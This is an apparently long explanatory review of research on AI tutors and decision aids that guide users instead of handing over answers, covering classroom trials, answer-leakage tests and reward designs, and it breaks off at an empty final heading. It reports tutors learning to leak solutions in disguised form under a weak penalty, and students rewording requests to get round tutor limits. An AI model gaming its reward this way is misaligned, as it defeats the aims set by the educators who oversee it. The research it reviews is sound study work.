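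The result is only marginally significant and is the most favourable of several comparisons, so it could easily shrink in a repeat. It also comes from one supervised lesson with a new tool. Only a trial as long as the Khanmigo one could show whether pupils would still read the tutor's questions in the fortieth lesson.

### A university assistant that few students opened

University students can ignore a tutor even more easily because they mostly study when and how they like. Before offering a new "virtual study assistant" to its whole campus, the University of Maryland had researchers test it in the autumn of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the results in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and searched materials the instructor had selected, such as slides and video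 transcripts, for passages relevant to each question. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant.

Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 SD, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also did much less on the course website, where students submitted assignments, took quizzes and posted in discussions (0.90 SD less among sections of the same course). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to college as for other students.

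Students mostly used the assistant as a source of answers. About 73.8% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11.3% were for practice or test preparation. Only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, the kind of request a guiding tutor relies on most.

This seems to fit what happened to the Turkish pupils with the unrestricted chatbot, who practised well and then did worse in the exam. But the Maryland students can hardly have suffered the same harm, because so few of them used the assistant. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), Bartanen, an education professor, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and around 40% of those had a single session. Most courses had almost no use. Bartanen thinks the low use is the paper's most important finding, and that such large effects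 from a tool that hardly anyone used aren't credible.

A rough calculation supports him. If the assistant had harmed only the 15% who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD each to lower the average by 0.37 SD. That would take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. Their participation on the course website would have had to drop by 6 SD each, which is practically impossible. Use may have been higher than 15% in the sections that the researchers matched most closely, but even at 30%, each user's grade would have had to fall by more than 1 SD.

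Most of the difference must therefore have come from students who never opened the assistant, or from their instructors. An official AI tool on the course page may have made students feel freer to use other chatbots, which were available to everyone. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only 30 instructors, and some grade more strictly or set more online quizzes than others. If random assignment happened to put a few strict graders in the group with the assistant, grades there would have been lower even if the tool had no effect.

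The trial also provides little evidence about how guiding students compares with giving them answers. Instructors could choose between a default mode that gave direct answers and a tutoring mode that led students towards the answer. Only two instructors had the tutoring mode switched on at the end of term. Comparing their classes with the others wouldn't reliably show the mode's effect, because two instructors are too few and they chose the mode themselves.

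The university hasn't treated the result as proof of harm. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, Palmer (2026) quotes the provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying the study produced no clear findings. Maryland is holding back the wider launch while it works out what would help students and staff use such tools well.

### Tools that instructors designed themselves

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* found the opposite in a much larger trial. Instructors built AI tools for their own classes in subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their tools immediately or a term later.

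They then compared how much each class's exam scores had changed since the same instructor last taught the course. The change was larger in classes with AI, by 0.32 SD when they analysed individual students and by 0.26 SD when they analysed class averages. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.06 to 0.59 and 0.02 to 0.51. Students took the exams in person under supervision, so the scores reflect what they could do without AI.

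To be sure of that, the researchers left out ten sets of results from courses where students might have used AI during the assessment. They had a good reason to do this, but it is a weakness that they hadn't planned it in advance. The scores also came from each course's own assessments, and instructors knew whether they were using their new tool, so someone who has spent weeks building a practice tutor may teach closer to the exam without meaning to. The researchers guarded against some of this by making instructors name their measures before the random draw and by dropping courses whose assessments changed a lot.

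It is unclear whether guidance caused the gains, because the average class used AI for three different purposes. In 19 classes, instructors built coaching tools that used some form of Socratic questioning, and most instructors had students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before giving them answers. One student liked that the tool gave hints on homework instead of answering right away. But 18 classes had tutors for practice and exam preparation, 25 had tools that helped students find course materials, and others had simulations or role-plays with AI characters. A gain in a class with a Socratic coach might have come from the coach or from the unlimited practice questions, which students praised most.

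The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't tell which tools worked best, because there were so many combinations and so few classes. No class got a version of the same tool that simply answered questions. Neither university trial can show whether it is better to guide students or to give them answers, because almost everyone who used the assistant at Maryland had the answering mode, and guidance at the 19 universities was combined with much else.

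The researchers think the gains came from letting instructors design the tools, whereas in Maryland the university supplied a ready-made one. This is plausible, since an instructor knows where students go wrong and can fix a tool that isn't helping. But the trial compared instructor-designed AI only with no new AI, not with a standard tool, so the explanation remains a guess. The two trials also differ in subjects, in how they measured learning and probably in how much students used the tools.

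The evidence on that last point is thin. Some instructors built the AI into in-class activities, where students could hardly avoid it. Yet about half of the instructors said in interviews that use was uneven or depended on the situation, and one reported that some students used the tool a lot "while the rest used it once". Attendance, homework and other measures of engagement didn't detectably change.

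### From access to use, and from use to learning

Low use makes it hard to tell whether a tutor works. Suppose a guiding tutor raises scores by 0.3 SD for students who use it. If 15% of a class uses it and the rest are unaffected, the class average rises by only 0.045 SD. The second-year estimate in Tennessee had a margin of error of about ±0.08 SD, so even a trial of that size could easily miss such a gain. If a trial finds that access has no effect, the tutor may not help, or it may help but too few students used it.

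Motivation is again a problem when a study compares people who used the tutor with people who didn't. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that a school district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The regular users may have scored higher because they were keener on maths.

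In Arizona, half of the pupils reached two problems a week. Pupils usually use educational software far less. By a common rule of thumb, only about 5% use it as much as its makers recommend. The higher use in Arizona could be because teachers chose and assigned the problems, or because pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. But two problems a week is a low threshold, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week.

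Scheduled sessions in Tennessee, like teachers' assignments in Arizona, reliably got pupils to practise, since an exercise was the only thing on the screen that they had to do. Talking to Khanmigo was optional, and the sessions did not make pupils do it. During the second year, pupils still in the sessions went from 42 to 48 minutes of practice a week, while their chats stayed at about 2.6. A school that counted only minutes on the site would have mistaken the extra practice for a success of the AI tutor.

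Scheduling time for an AI tutor doesn't always get pupils to use it. *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them* describes two trials in which about 350 elementary-school pupils were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for two half-hour sessions a week. They used it very little, although both districts had set aside time for it. Pupils who had a human tutor to encourage them used the software more, but Oreopoulos and Low note that their reading scores didn't improve. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports that a research brief reached the same conclusion about AI tutors more generally, finding that human oversight improves engagement but not achievement.

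More use of a tutor doesn't guarantee more learning, because pupils can spend time on it without thinking any harder. The NUMI experiment is encouraging because it changed what pupils did when they made a mistake, which is when a hint can address a specific error. Khan Academy's redesign also focuses on that moment, by asking pupils to explain their answers.

To find out whether that works, researchers would need to give every pupil the same exercises and tutor, and randomly vary whether the tutor asks for an explanation. They could then see whether pupils who are asked explain more, and whether they do better on a later test without AI. Khan Academy is giving the redesigned version to all its partner districts this school year, so such an experiment would have to switch the prompts off for some pupils.

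## How models are instructed and trained to guide rather than answer

Khanmigo's developers started with a language model that tends to answer whatever people ask, and they had to restrain that tendency, which comes partly from training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then usually adjusts it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible replies to the same message, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. The raters normally judge single replies rather than whole conversations, so a reply that asks a question looks incomplete.

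*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. In one reply, the assistant supplies finished code, which also deletes common words such as "the", although the user never asked for that. In the other, it asks how the user wants the text split and what should happen if there is an error. An automated rating of helpfulness favoured the finished code. Both replies scored zero on a check of whether the task was done, because the code was wrong and the second reply had no code yet. The question scored clearly higher only when the researchers continued both conversations for a few turns and evaluated the results.

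Training a model on single replies does little to encourage clarifying questions. In a test with questions the researchers knew were ambiguous, GPT-4o asked for clarification only 15% of the time. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes an early correction, in which raters compare replies by the answer each one eventually leads to. If a clarifying question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

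Scoring a model over more turns of conversation is not enough to make it a tutor. If the score is based on finished homework, giving the student the solution is still the best strategy.

### Study modes

The simplest way to make a model guide rather than answer is to change its instructions without retraining it. OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and in the same year Anthropic released a learning mode for Claude and Google released Guided Learning for Gemini. In these modes, the assistant asks what the user already knows, breaks the problem into steps, and checks understanding before moving on.

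According to OpenAI's launch announcement, study mode ran on written instructions that the company drafted with teachers and other specialists. OpenAI accepted some inconsistent behaviour in exchange for being able to revise these instructions quickly. Besides using instructions, Google built the abilities of LearnLM, its tutoring model, into Gemini.

A user can switch study mode off at any point or paste the same problem into an ordinary chat. This suits an adult who has decided to learn something and may sometimes just need the answer, but it makes study mode a weak safeguard for a pupil with homework due, as the students showed when they turned off their tutor's guardrails.

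Instructions are also an imprecise way to get a model to ask good questions. Wu and colleagues told one model to ask for clarification when needed, but it kept asking even when nothing was unclear. One user complained that it repeated the same questions "over and over".

Some designers instead restrict how people can use the model. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a tutor for a programming course at Ashoka University in India that accepts eight queries a day and requires students to show their attempt first. Within three weeks, students had moved from vague complaints that their code didn't work to more precise questions, and about three quarters of them regularly wrote useful reflections on what they had learned. However, the study had no comparison group, and students in an introductory course may learn to ask better questions anyway. Some students also tried to get round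 the limits by rewording requests for solutions.

### How often tutors leak the answer

A tutor can give the solution away despite firm instructions. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured answer leakage for seven programming tutors in July 2026. Instructors and teaching assistants wrote 600 queries, including 60 designed to extract a direct answer. A reply counted as a leak if it gave more help than the course rules allowed, such as complete code when students should have had only a hint.

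Two tutors relied on instructions to be Socratic and protect academic integrity. The one running on GPT-4o-mini leaked on 22.7% of the restricted queries, and the one running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B leaked on 25.4%. A Llama tutor that could search the course materials, but had no rules about how much help to give, leaked on 31.2%. In one case it reproduced nearly complete code from the instructions for a lab exercise. Adding the rules for each assignment brought leakage down to 19.1%, and having the model check its own reply brought it to 17.8%.

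EduGuard, the researchers' own system, leaked the solution in 9.8% of cases. It classifies the request and chooses a type of help, such as a hint or an explanation, before writing. It then checks the draft for unsupported claims and leaks, and rewrites it once if necessary. If the rewrite also fails, it declines to give the solution and offers guidance instead. Choosing the type of help mattered most, since leakage rose to 27.0% without that step.

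These rates come from small, older models, and current ones may leak less. But each tutor gave only one reply per query, and a real student who gets a hint can ask again. If every attempt had the same 9.8% chance of success, a student who tried five times would get the solution about 40% of the time. A reply that counts as a leak in one course may also be good help in another, because instructors differ in what they allow.

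### LearnLM and the tutors who checked its messages

Unlike instructions, fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer continues training the model on examples of the desired behaviour, in this case conversations in which a tutor teaches well. LearnLM is the best-known model trained this way. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of LearnLM with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025.

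The pupils used Eedi, a maths site with multiple-choice questions, for an hour a week. When they got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a hint written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the site chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Pupils couldn't see which they had. LearnLM received the question, the wrong answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and instructions to guide the pupil without revealing the answer.

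Seventeen experienced teachers did both jobs. When supervising, they read every message before the pupil saw it and edited it until they would have been happy to send it themselves. They approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with only one or two characters changed, often to remove an emoji.

| Correct answers after help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
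| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one further attempt on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because pupils answered that question without any help on it. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Both kinds of chat probably beat the written hints, although no group received direct answers.

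The trial tested LearnLM and an expert together, so it can't show how pupils would do with LearnLM alone. The 76.4% approval rate is for single messages, and a conversation contains several. If edits were spread at random, only about 7% of conversations with ten drafts would need no substantial edit. In practice, the edits probably clustered in difficult conversations, where an unsupervised tutor could also do the most harm.

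The supervising tutors most often edited LearnLM's messages to change the pace before the pupil lost patience (44.3% of edits). LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had got it and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone. A review of the edited messages found only five factual mistakes, but it would have missed any error in a message that a tutor had approved unchanged.

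Supervising LearnLM may have helped the human tutors too. Some said they had picked up new questions from its drafts, and if they used these when tutoring alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. The trial also can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning from that of the detailed instructions and the notes on misconceptions, because no group had an ordinary model with the same information.

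Fine-tuning on good examples doesn't always work. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on tutoring conversations that automated judges had accepted. After training, the model gave away the solution in 36.0% of test conversations, up from 29.3%, and its own score on a set of school maths problems fell from 86.8% to 79.5%.

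### Scoring a whole conversation

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, changes the training reward to score a reply by how the conversation turns out. Waiting for real people to finish each conversation would be slow and expensive, so a second language model plays the user. It has a hidden goal, such as getting a particular article written, and imitates how people gradually reveal what they want.

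In the example of the text file, training would go through these steps:

1. The model writes several candidate replies to the request. One contains finished code and another asks how to split the text.
2. For each candidate, the simulated user responds and the conversation continues for a set number of turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computing cost.
3. A scoring formula rates each conversation. It adds points if the final code works and if another language model judges the exchange engaging, and deducts points for length.
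4. The average over the simulated continuations becomes the score of the original reply. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

The question now scores well because the simulated user answers it and the next version of the code works. The deduction for length keeps the model from asking endless questions.

With a small Llama model, the method raised the share of programming tasks completed from 9.3% to 13.0% and the share of hard maths problems solved from 11.0% to 16.5%. Telling the same model to ask questions raised these shares only to 11.0% and 12.5%. These tests used simulated users, but Wu and colleagues also paid 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three versions of the model.

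Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. They also spent 10.4% less time, even though the assistant asked them questions. One said it had made them think of things they had never thought of, while a user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

Participants rated their own documents, which they had just spent about half an hour on, and no independent reader checked the quality. No one tested whether participants could write better afterwards without the assistant. CollabLLM's score rewards a question for improving the document, not for making the user think or helping them write better on their own.

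CollabLLM also asked for clarification when it wasn't needed. On another set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, far more often than GPT-4o. But it failed to answer 28% of the clear ones directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Whether this is better overall depends on how often people's questions are ambiguous.

### Testing a simulated student afterwards

A tutor's score has to depend on what the student can do. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had a language model play a student who could solve a given maths problem only some of the time. After a conversation of up to 16 turns with the tutor, the simulated student tried the problem several more times. The tutor's basic score was the share of these attempts that were correct.

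That score alone produced a tutor that told the student the answer. Other language models therefore read each conversation and judged whether the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful. If any of them objected, the tutor lost a fixed penalty, written λ:

score = share of correct attempts − λ (if a judge objects)

Suppose a student always succeeds when told the answer and succeeds 60% of the time when given good hints. If λ is 0.25, telling scores 0.75, which is still higher than the 0.60 for hinting. If λ is 0.5, telling scores only 0.50, so the tutor scores higher by hinting.

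| Training | Student's gain in solving the problem | Conversations with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Rewarding success without a penalty tripled the leakage. A moderate penalty then removed most of it with a fairly small drop in problems solved, but leakage didn't fall steadily as the penalty rose. A tutor trained with λ at 1.0 leaked more than one trained at 0.75. Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned to give away most of the solution without stating the answer, such as by reducing the problem to "2+3=?" and leaving the student to do the addition.

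The test is much easier to pass than the exam in the Turkish trial. The simulated student attempts the same problem right after the conversation, with the full transcript still available, so it can pass by copying a leaked answer. Even when the tutor gives hints without leaking the answer, passing shows only that the conversation contained enough information to solve that problem, whereas a real pupil would have to remember the method and use it on another one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test on new problems would be better, and they haven't tried their tutor with real students.

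*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses a model that predicts only whether the student's next reply will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect reply, the model ranks the correct one higher 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tutor could raise the predicted chance of a correct reply by asking easier questions, so the method also needs separate criteria for good teaching.

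### Models that stop reasoning to ask

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they reply. If the user has left out a key fact, these models often detect the gap but fill it with an assumption and continue. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a model to interrupt its reasoning with a question for the user.

In one study, researchers took worked solutions from another model and found the steps where that model had been least certain of its next words. At those steps they inserted a question and an invented reply from the user, then trained their own model on the result. The model learned the format but not when a question was worth asking, and its accuracy on maths conversations fell from 15.2% to 9.7%. Further training with a simulated user raised it to 32.7%.

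During that practice, the model received a reward only if its final answer was right. The reward was a base amount plus a bonus for useful questions, and the bonus shrank with each additional question. When the researchers rewarded only the usefulness of the questions, the model asked too many. When they rewarded only brevity, it committed to an answer too early and accuracy dropped to 25.1%.

Because the formula gives the bonus only if the model has asked something, a right answer after one very useful question can score twice as high as a right answer without any questions. This may be why the model failed to answer 29% of clear questions directly on the test also used for CollabLLM.

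*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* trains models with a reward that gives one point for a right answer and half a point for asking when a fact is missing, and deducts half a point for asking when nothing is missing. Before training, the smallest model tested almost never asked. Afterwards it asked a question on 97% of the incomplete problems and 6% of the complete ones, and its accuracy on the complete ones fell by about two percentage points. This reward is unusually easy to apply to school maths, because the researchers removed the numbers themselves and so knew exactly when a question was justified.

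Chen and colleagues also collected about 500 judgments from people who didn't know which model they were using. These judges preferred the new model in 52% of comparisons and an ordinary reasoning model in 20%. But the judges were eight members of the research group, and every problem had a fact missing, so a model that always asked questions would have had an advantage.

### When the simulated user misleads the training

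All these methods adapt the assistant to a simulated user, which can have knowledge a real user would lack. Chen and colleagues tested their model on trivia questions and let it question the simulated user. It scored 25.6% with a weak simulated user and 45.5% with a stronger one, GPT-4o-mini, which answers 81.4% of these questions correctly by itself. The researchers credit their model with recognising gaps in its knowledge, but much of the gain probably came from a simulated user that could supply the facts. People who ask trivia questions usually can't supply those facts, and would find it strange to be asked for them.

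Simulated students are also more cooperative than real ones. They read every hint, reply to every question and never give up, so a tutor trained on them isn't penalized for being tedious and can't learn when to stop. In Tennessee, real pupils seldom messaged Khanmigo after a mistake, and supervisors in the LearnLM trial often had to step in before pupils lost patience.

A model standing in for a student may also make mistakes that the real student wouldn't. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated chess players with records of real ones. GPT-5.4, told to imitate a particular player, matched that player's move 23% of the time. A much smaller model, trained on real games and then on that player's own moves, matched it 51% of the time.

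They then trained chess tutors on simulated players, and eight competitive players rated the advice. The tutor trained on players simulated by GPT-5.4 avoided misleading factual errors in 71.6% of ratings, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor without this training. The training apparently made it slightly less accurate, though the gap is only three ratings out of 74. A third tutor, trained on a version of the small model that imitated players in general rather than one particular player, reached 90.5%. But its training also included an extra penalty for misdescribing the board, which could explain much of that lead, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a more realistic simulated student produces a better tutor.

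Yang and colleagues' simulated players switched to the better move 91% of the time after receiving guidance. They were therefore teachable, which training requires, but not necessarily realistic. A language model had written the guidance and a chess program had determined the better move, so there was no record of what the real players would have done with the same advice. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a way to tie the imitation more closely to real behaviour by training the simulated student on messages that real students wrote.

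The LearnLM results show the risk of choosing a tutor by simulation alone. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, a version of LearnLM gave away the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but it raised the simulated student's success rate by 4.3 percentage points, less than an untrained small model did. A school might have rejected it on that evidence. Real pupils did well with LearnLM, although their questions were easier and a teacher checked the messages.

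### What developers' rules ask of a general assistant

Most people who use an assistant never open a study mode, so how it responds to them depends on the general rules that AI companies publish for their models and use in training them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the instructions of the developer, the company building a product, priority over the user's when the two conflict. In an example from the first edition (2024), a developer tells a maths tutor never to give the answer, and the assistant should keep giving hints even if the student says to ignore that instruction. A school can therefore buy a tutor that is meant to withhold answers even when students ask for them, but someone using ordinary ChatGPT has no such developer setting rules and can simply ask for the solution.

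For other conversations, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an assistant that helps users make their own best decisions and discusses contested questions without promoting an agenda. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. The foundation, however, is faithfulness to human intent. The assistant should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value, so someone who asks for a finished letter should normally get one.

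The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. But it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then just write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't good for them.

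Both companies thus have their models answer plain requests by default, and guide users who want guidance or seem to need it. This avoids the paternalism of turning every request into a lesson, but it relies heavily on the model guessing the user's purpose from very little information. For example, a pupil may paste in an equation and type "solve this" either to check finished work or to avoid doing the work.

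## Decision aids that give evidence but no recommendation

A maths tutor withholds the answer so that the pupil learns to find it, but people who consult an AI about a decision usually want to decide well rather than to learn. The main reason to withhold a recommendation from them is to prevent over-reliance, since people often follow an AI's recommendation when they would have decided better alone. Adding an explanation to the recommendation doesn't reliably prevent this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that few people check each explanation, and that many take the mere presence of one as a sign that the AI is competent.

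### Making people think before they see the advice

The mildest remedy keeps the recommendation but gets people to think first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and doctors already use forms of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with AI advice. They showed 199 Americans pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals.

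Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing conditions, had to click a button to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
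| Made the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, but their overall results didn't improve. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This loss of about five points nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong. People with no AI did far better on those meals than people with forcing, so forcing removed only part of the over-reliance.

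People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64). On average, they also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy demanding mental work clearly liked and trusted them less.

Forcing also takes time, most obviously when people have to wait 30 seconds. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with people under time pressure. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who had to decide first, and were about as accurate.

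*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, then tested the same fact later with a new pair of meals and no help. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation chose better at the time but learned nothing, whether or not they had first made their own choice. People who saw only the explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, chose better and also learned. A repeat with 300 people found the same.

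This is good evidence that a recommendation can keep people from absorbing the information shown with it. But the simulated AI was always right, and anyone who reads that avocados are fatty and sees an avocado in one of the pictures has little left to work out. In most real decisions, the evidence conflicts and some of it is misleading.

### Letting the user choose what to examine

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a design for decision aids called evaluative AI. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence, the model for evaluative AI, asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, as often as you like, but never gives you an answer. Miller considers an AI with cognitive forcing to be like Bluster, because it still gives its opinion after a pause. Its explanations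 also cover only the option it recommends, which doesn't help a user considering a different one.

With evaluative AI, the user picks a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it. In Miller's example, a doctor has to identify a skin lesion that could be any of seven types. The system highlights three plausible ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then check melanoma in the same way before making the diagnosis.

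Miller bases the design on research into sensemaking, which found that experts quickly narrow a problem to a few possibilities and then look for evidence about each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did worse, as did those who kept an open mind about every option.

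Miller argues for evaluative AI but doesn't test it in an experiment. He reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but that is weak evidence of what people would use when busy. He expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort than a recommendation, and admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. He therefore recommends it for fairly important, infrequent decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore.

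### Weighing evidence and scoring judgments

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs a measure of how strongly each fact counts. One such measure is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observed fact x, it is:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

The likelihood ratio is P(x | h), the probability of observing x if the hypothesis is true, divided by P(x | not h), the probability of observing x if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the fact makes no difference.

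Take the shop owner who wondered whether a new checkout page had reduced orders. Suppose a drop beginning in the week of the launch is three times as likely if the page is at fault as if it isn't. Suppose also that nobody has complained about the page, which is half as likely if the page is at fault as if it isn't. With natural logarithms, the weights are 1.10 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41, or a ratio of 1.5. If the owner started with even odds, the odds are now 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the page is to blame.

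An owner who had good reason to doubt that explanation, and initially gave it only a 25% chance, would reach 33% with the same evidence. The system can therefore supply the weights and let the user set the starting odds.

The weights can be added only if the facts are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. If the owner's bank records show the same drop in the same week as the order figures, they are not new evidence. Adding another 1.10 for them would wrongly raise the chance to 82%.

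Researchers can grade a judgment such as "60%" with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). An owner who says 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the page was at fault and 0.6² = 0.36 if it wasn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The score discourages exaggeration. If the true chance is 60%, saying 60% scores 0.24 on average, while saying 90% scores 0.33.

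### House prices: fewer copied mistakes

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluative AI with 302 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses, such as age, location and construction quality, and judged how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group saw the model's recommendation and the weights of evidence for it. Another saw the same weights, but not which price they referred to. The evaluative AI group saw the weights for and against all three prices, without a recommendation.

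| | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for one unnamed price | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence on all three prices sharply reduced over-reliance, raised under-reliance by less than seven points, and did not slow them down. Just hiding the recommendation was much less effective. People who saw evidence for an unnamed price often ignored it, probably because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

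The improvement in the Brier score is harder to interpret because Le and colleagues scored only the probability that people gave to the price they chose. People could therefore improve their score by being less confident when they were wrong, without choosing the correct price more often.

The reliance figures give a rough idea of accuracy, because the researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong about exactly half of them. Their formula for over-reliance counts every wrong answer about the houses the model got wrong. If the figures follow that formula, people chose the right price 54% of the time with a recommendation and 61% of the time with evidence on all three prices. Their written definition counts only answers that repeat the model's mistake. If the figures follow that definition, the group given evidence on all three prices still did better if at least a third of its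 other answers about those houses were right, assuming the same share in both groups. People guessing between the two remaining prices would be right half the time, so evidence on all three prices probably did lead to better choices.

There was no group without AI, so it's unclear whether the evidence was better than no help. The evidence could also mislead people. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, there was strong evidence for a medium price and against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the right answer was high. When all the options start out equally likely, the option with the highest total weight of evidence is the model's own prediction, so a user who simply adds up the evidence follows the hidden recommendation.

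### Incomes: slower decisions and no gain

Kornowicz (2024) got a much less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He gave each of 375 participants in Germany descriptions of four real people, listing 20 characteristics such as age, education, part-time work and smoking. Participants estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income, and better estimates brought a larger bonus, up to £6. Unlike Le and colleagues, he included a group without AI.

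| Help | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown immediately | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, and the averages are imprecise because each person made only four estimates. But the evaluative group had the worst average, so the experiment gives no reason to think the design helped. All three groups with evidence took clearly longer than the group without AI, though they didn't report more mental effort.

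Kornowicz concludes that people engaged with the evidence only superficially. In the evaluative group, 57 of the 91 people opened the evidence on both sides for all four estimates, which is more than his conclusion suggests, though this doesn't show that they thought about it. When asked how they had decided, participants without AI named about three characteristics on average, while those in the evaluative group named 1.6. The evaluative group may have been cognitively offloading, relying on the system to select the facts that mattered. They may also have described the display instead of listing the facts in it.

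### Why the two tests disagree

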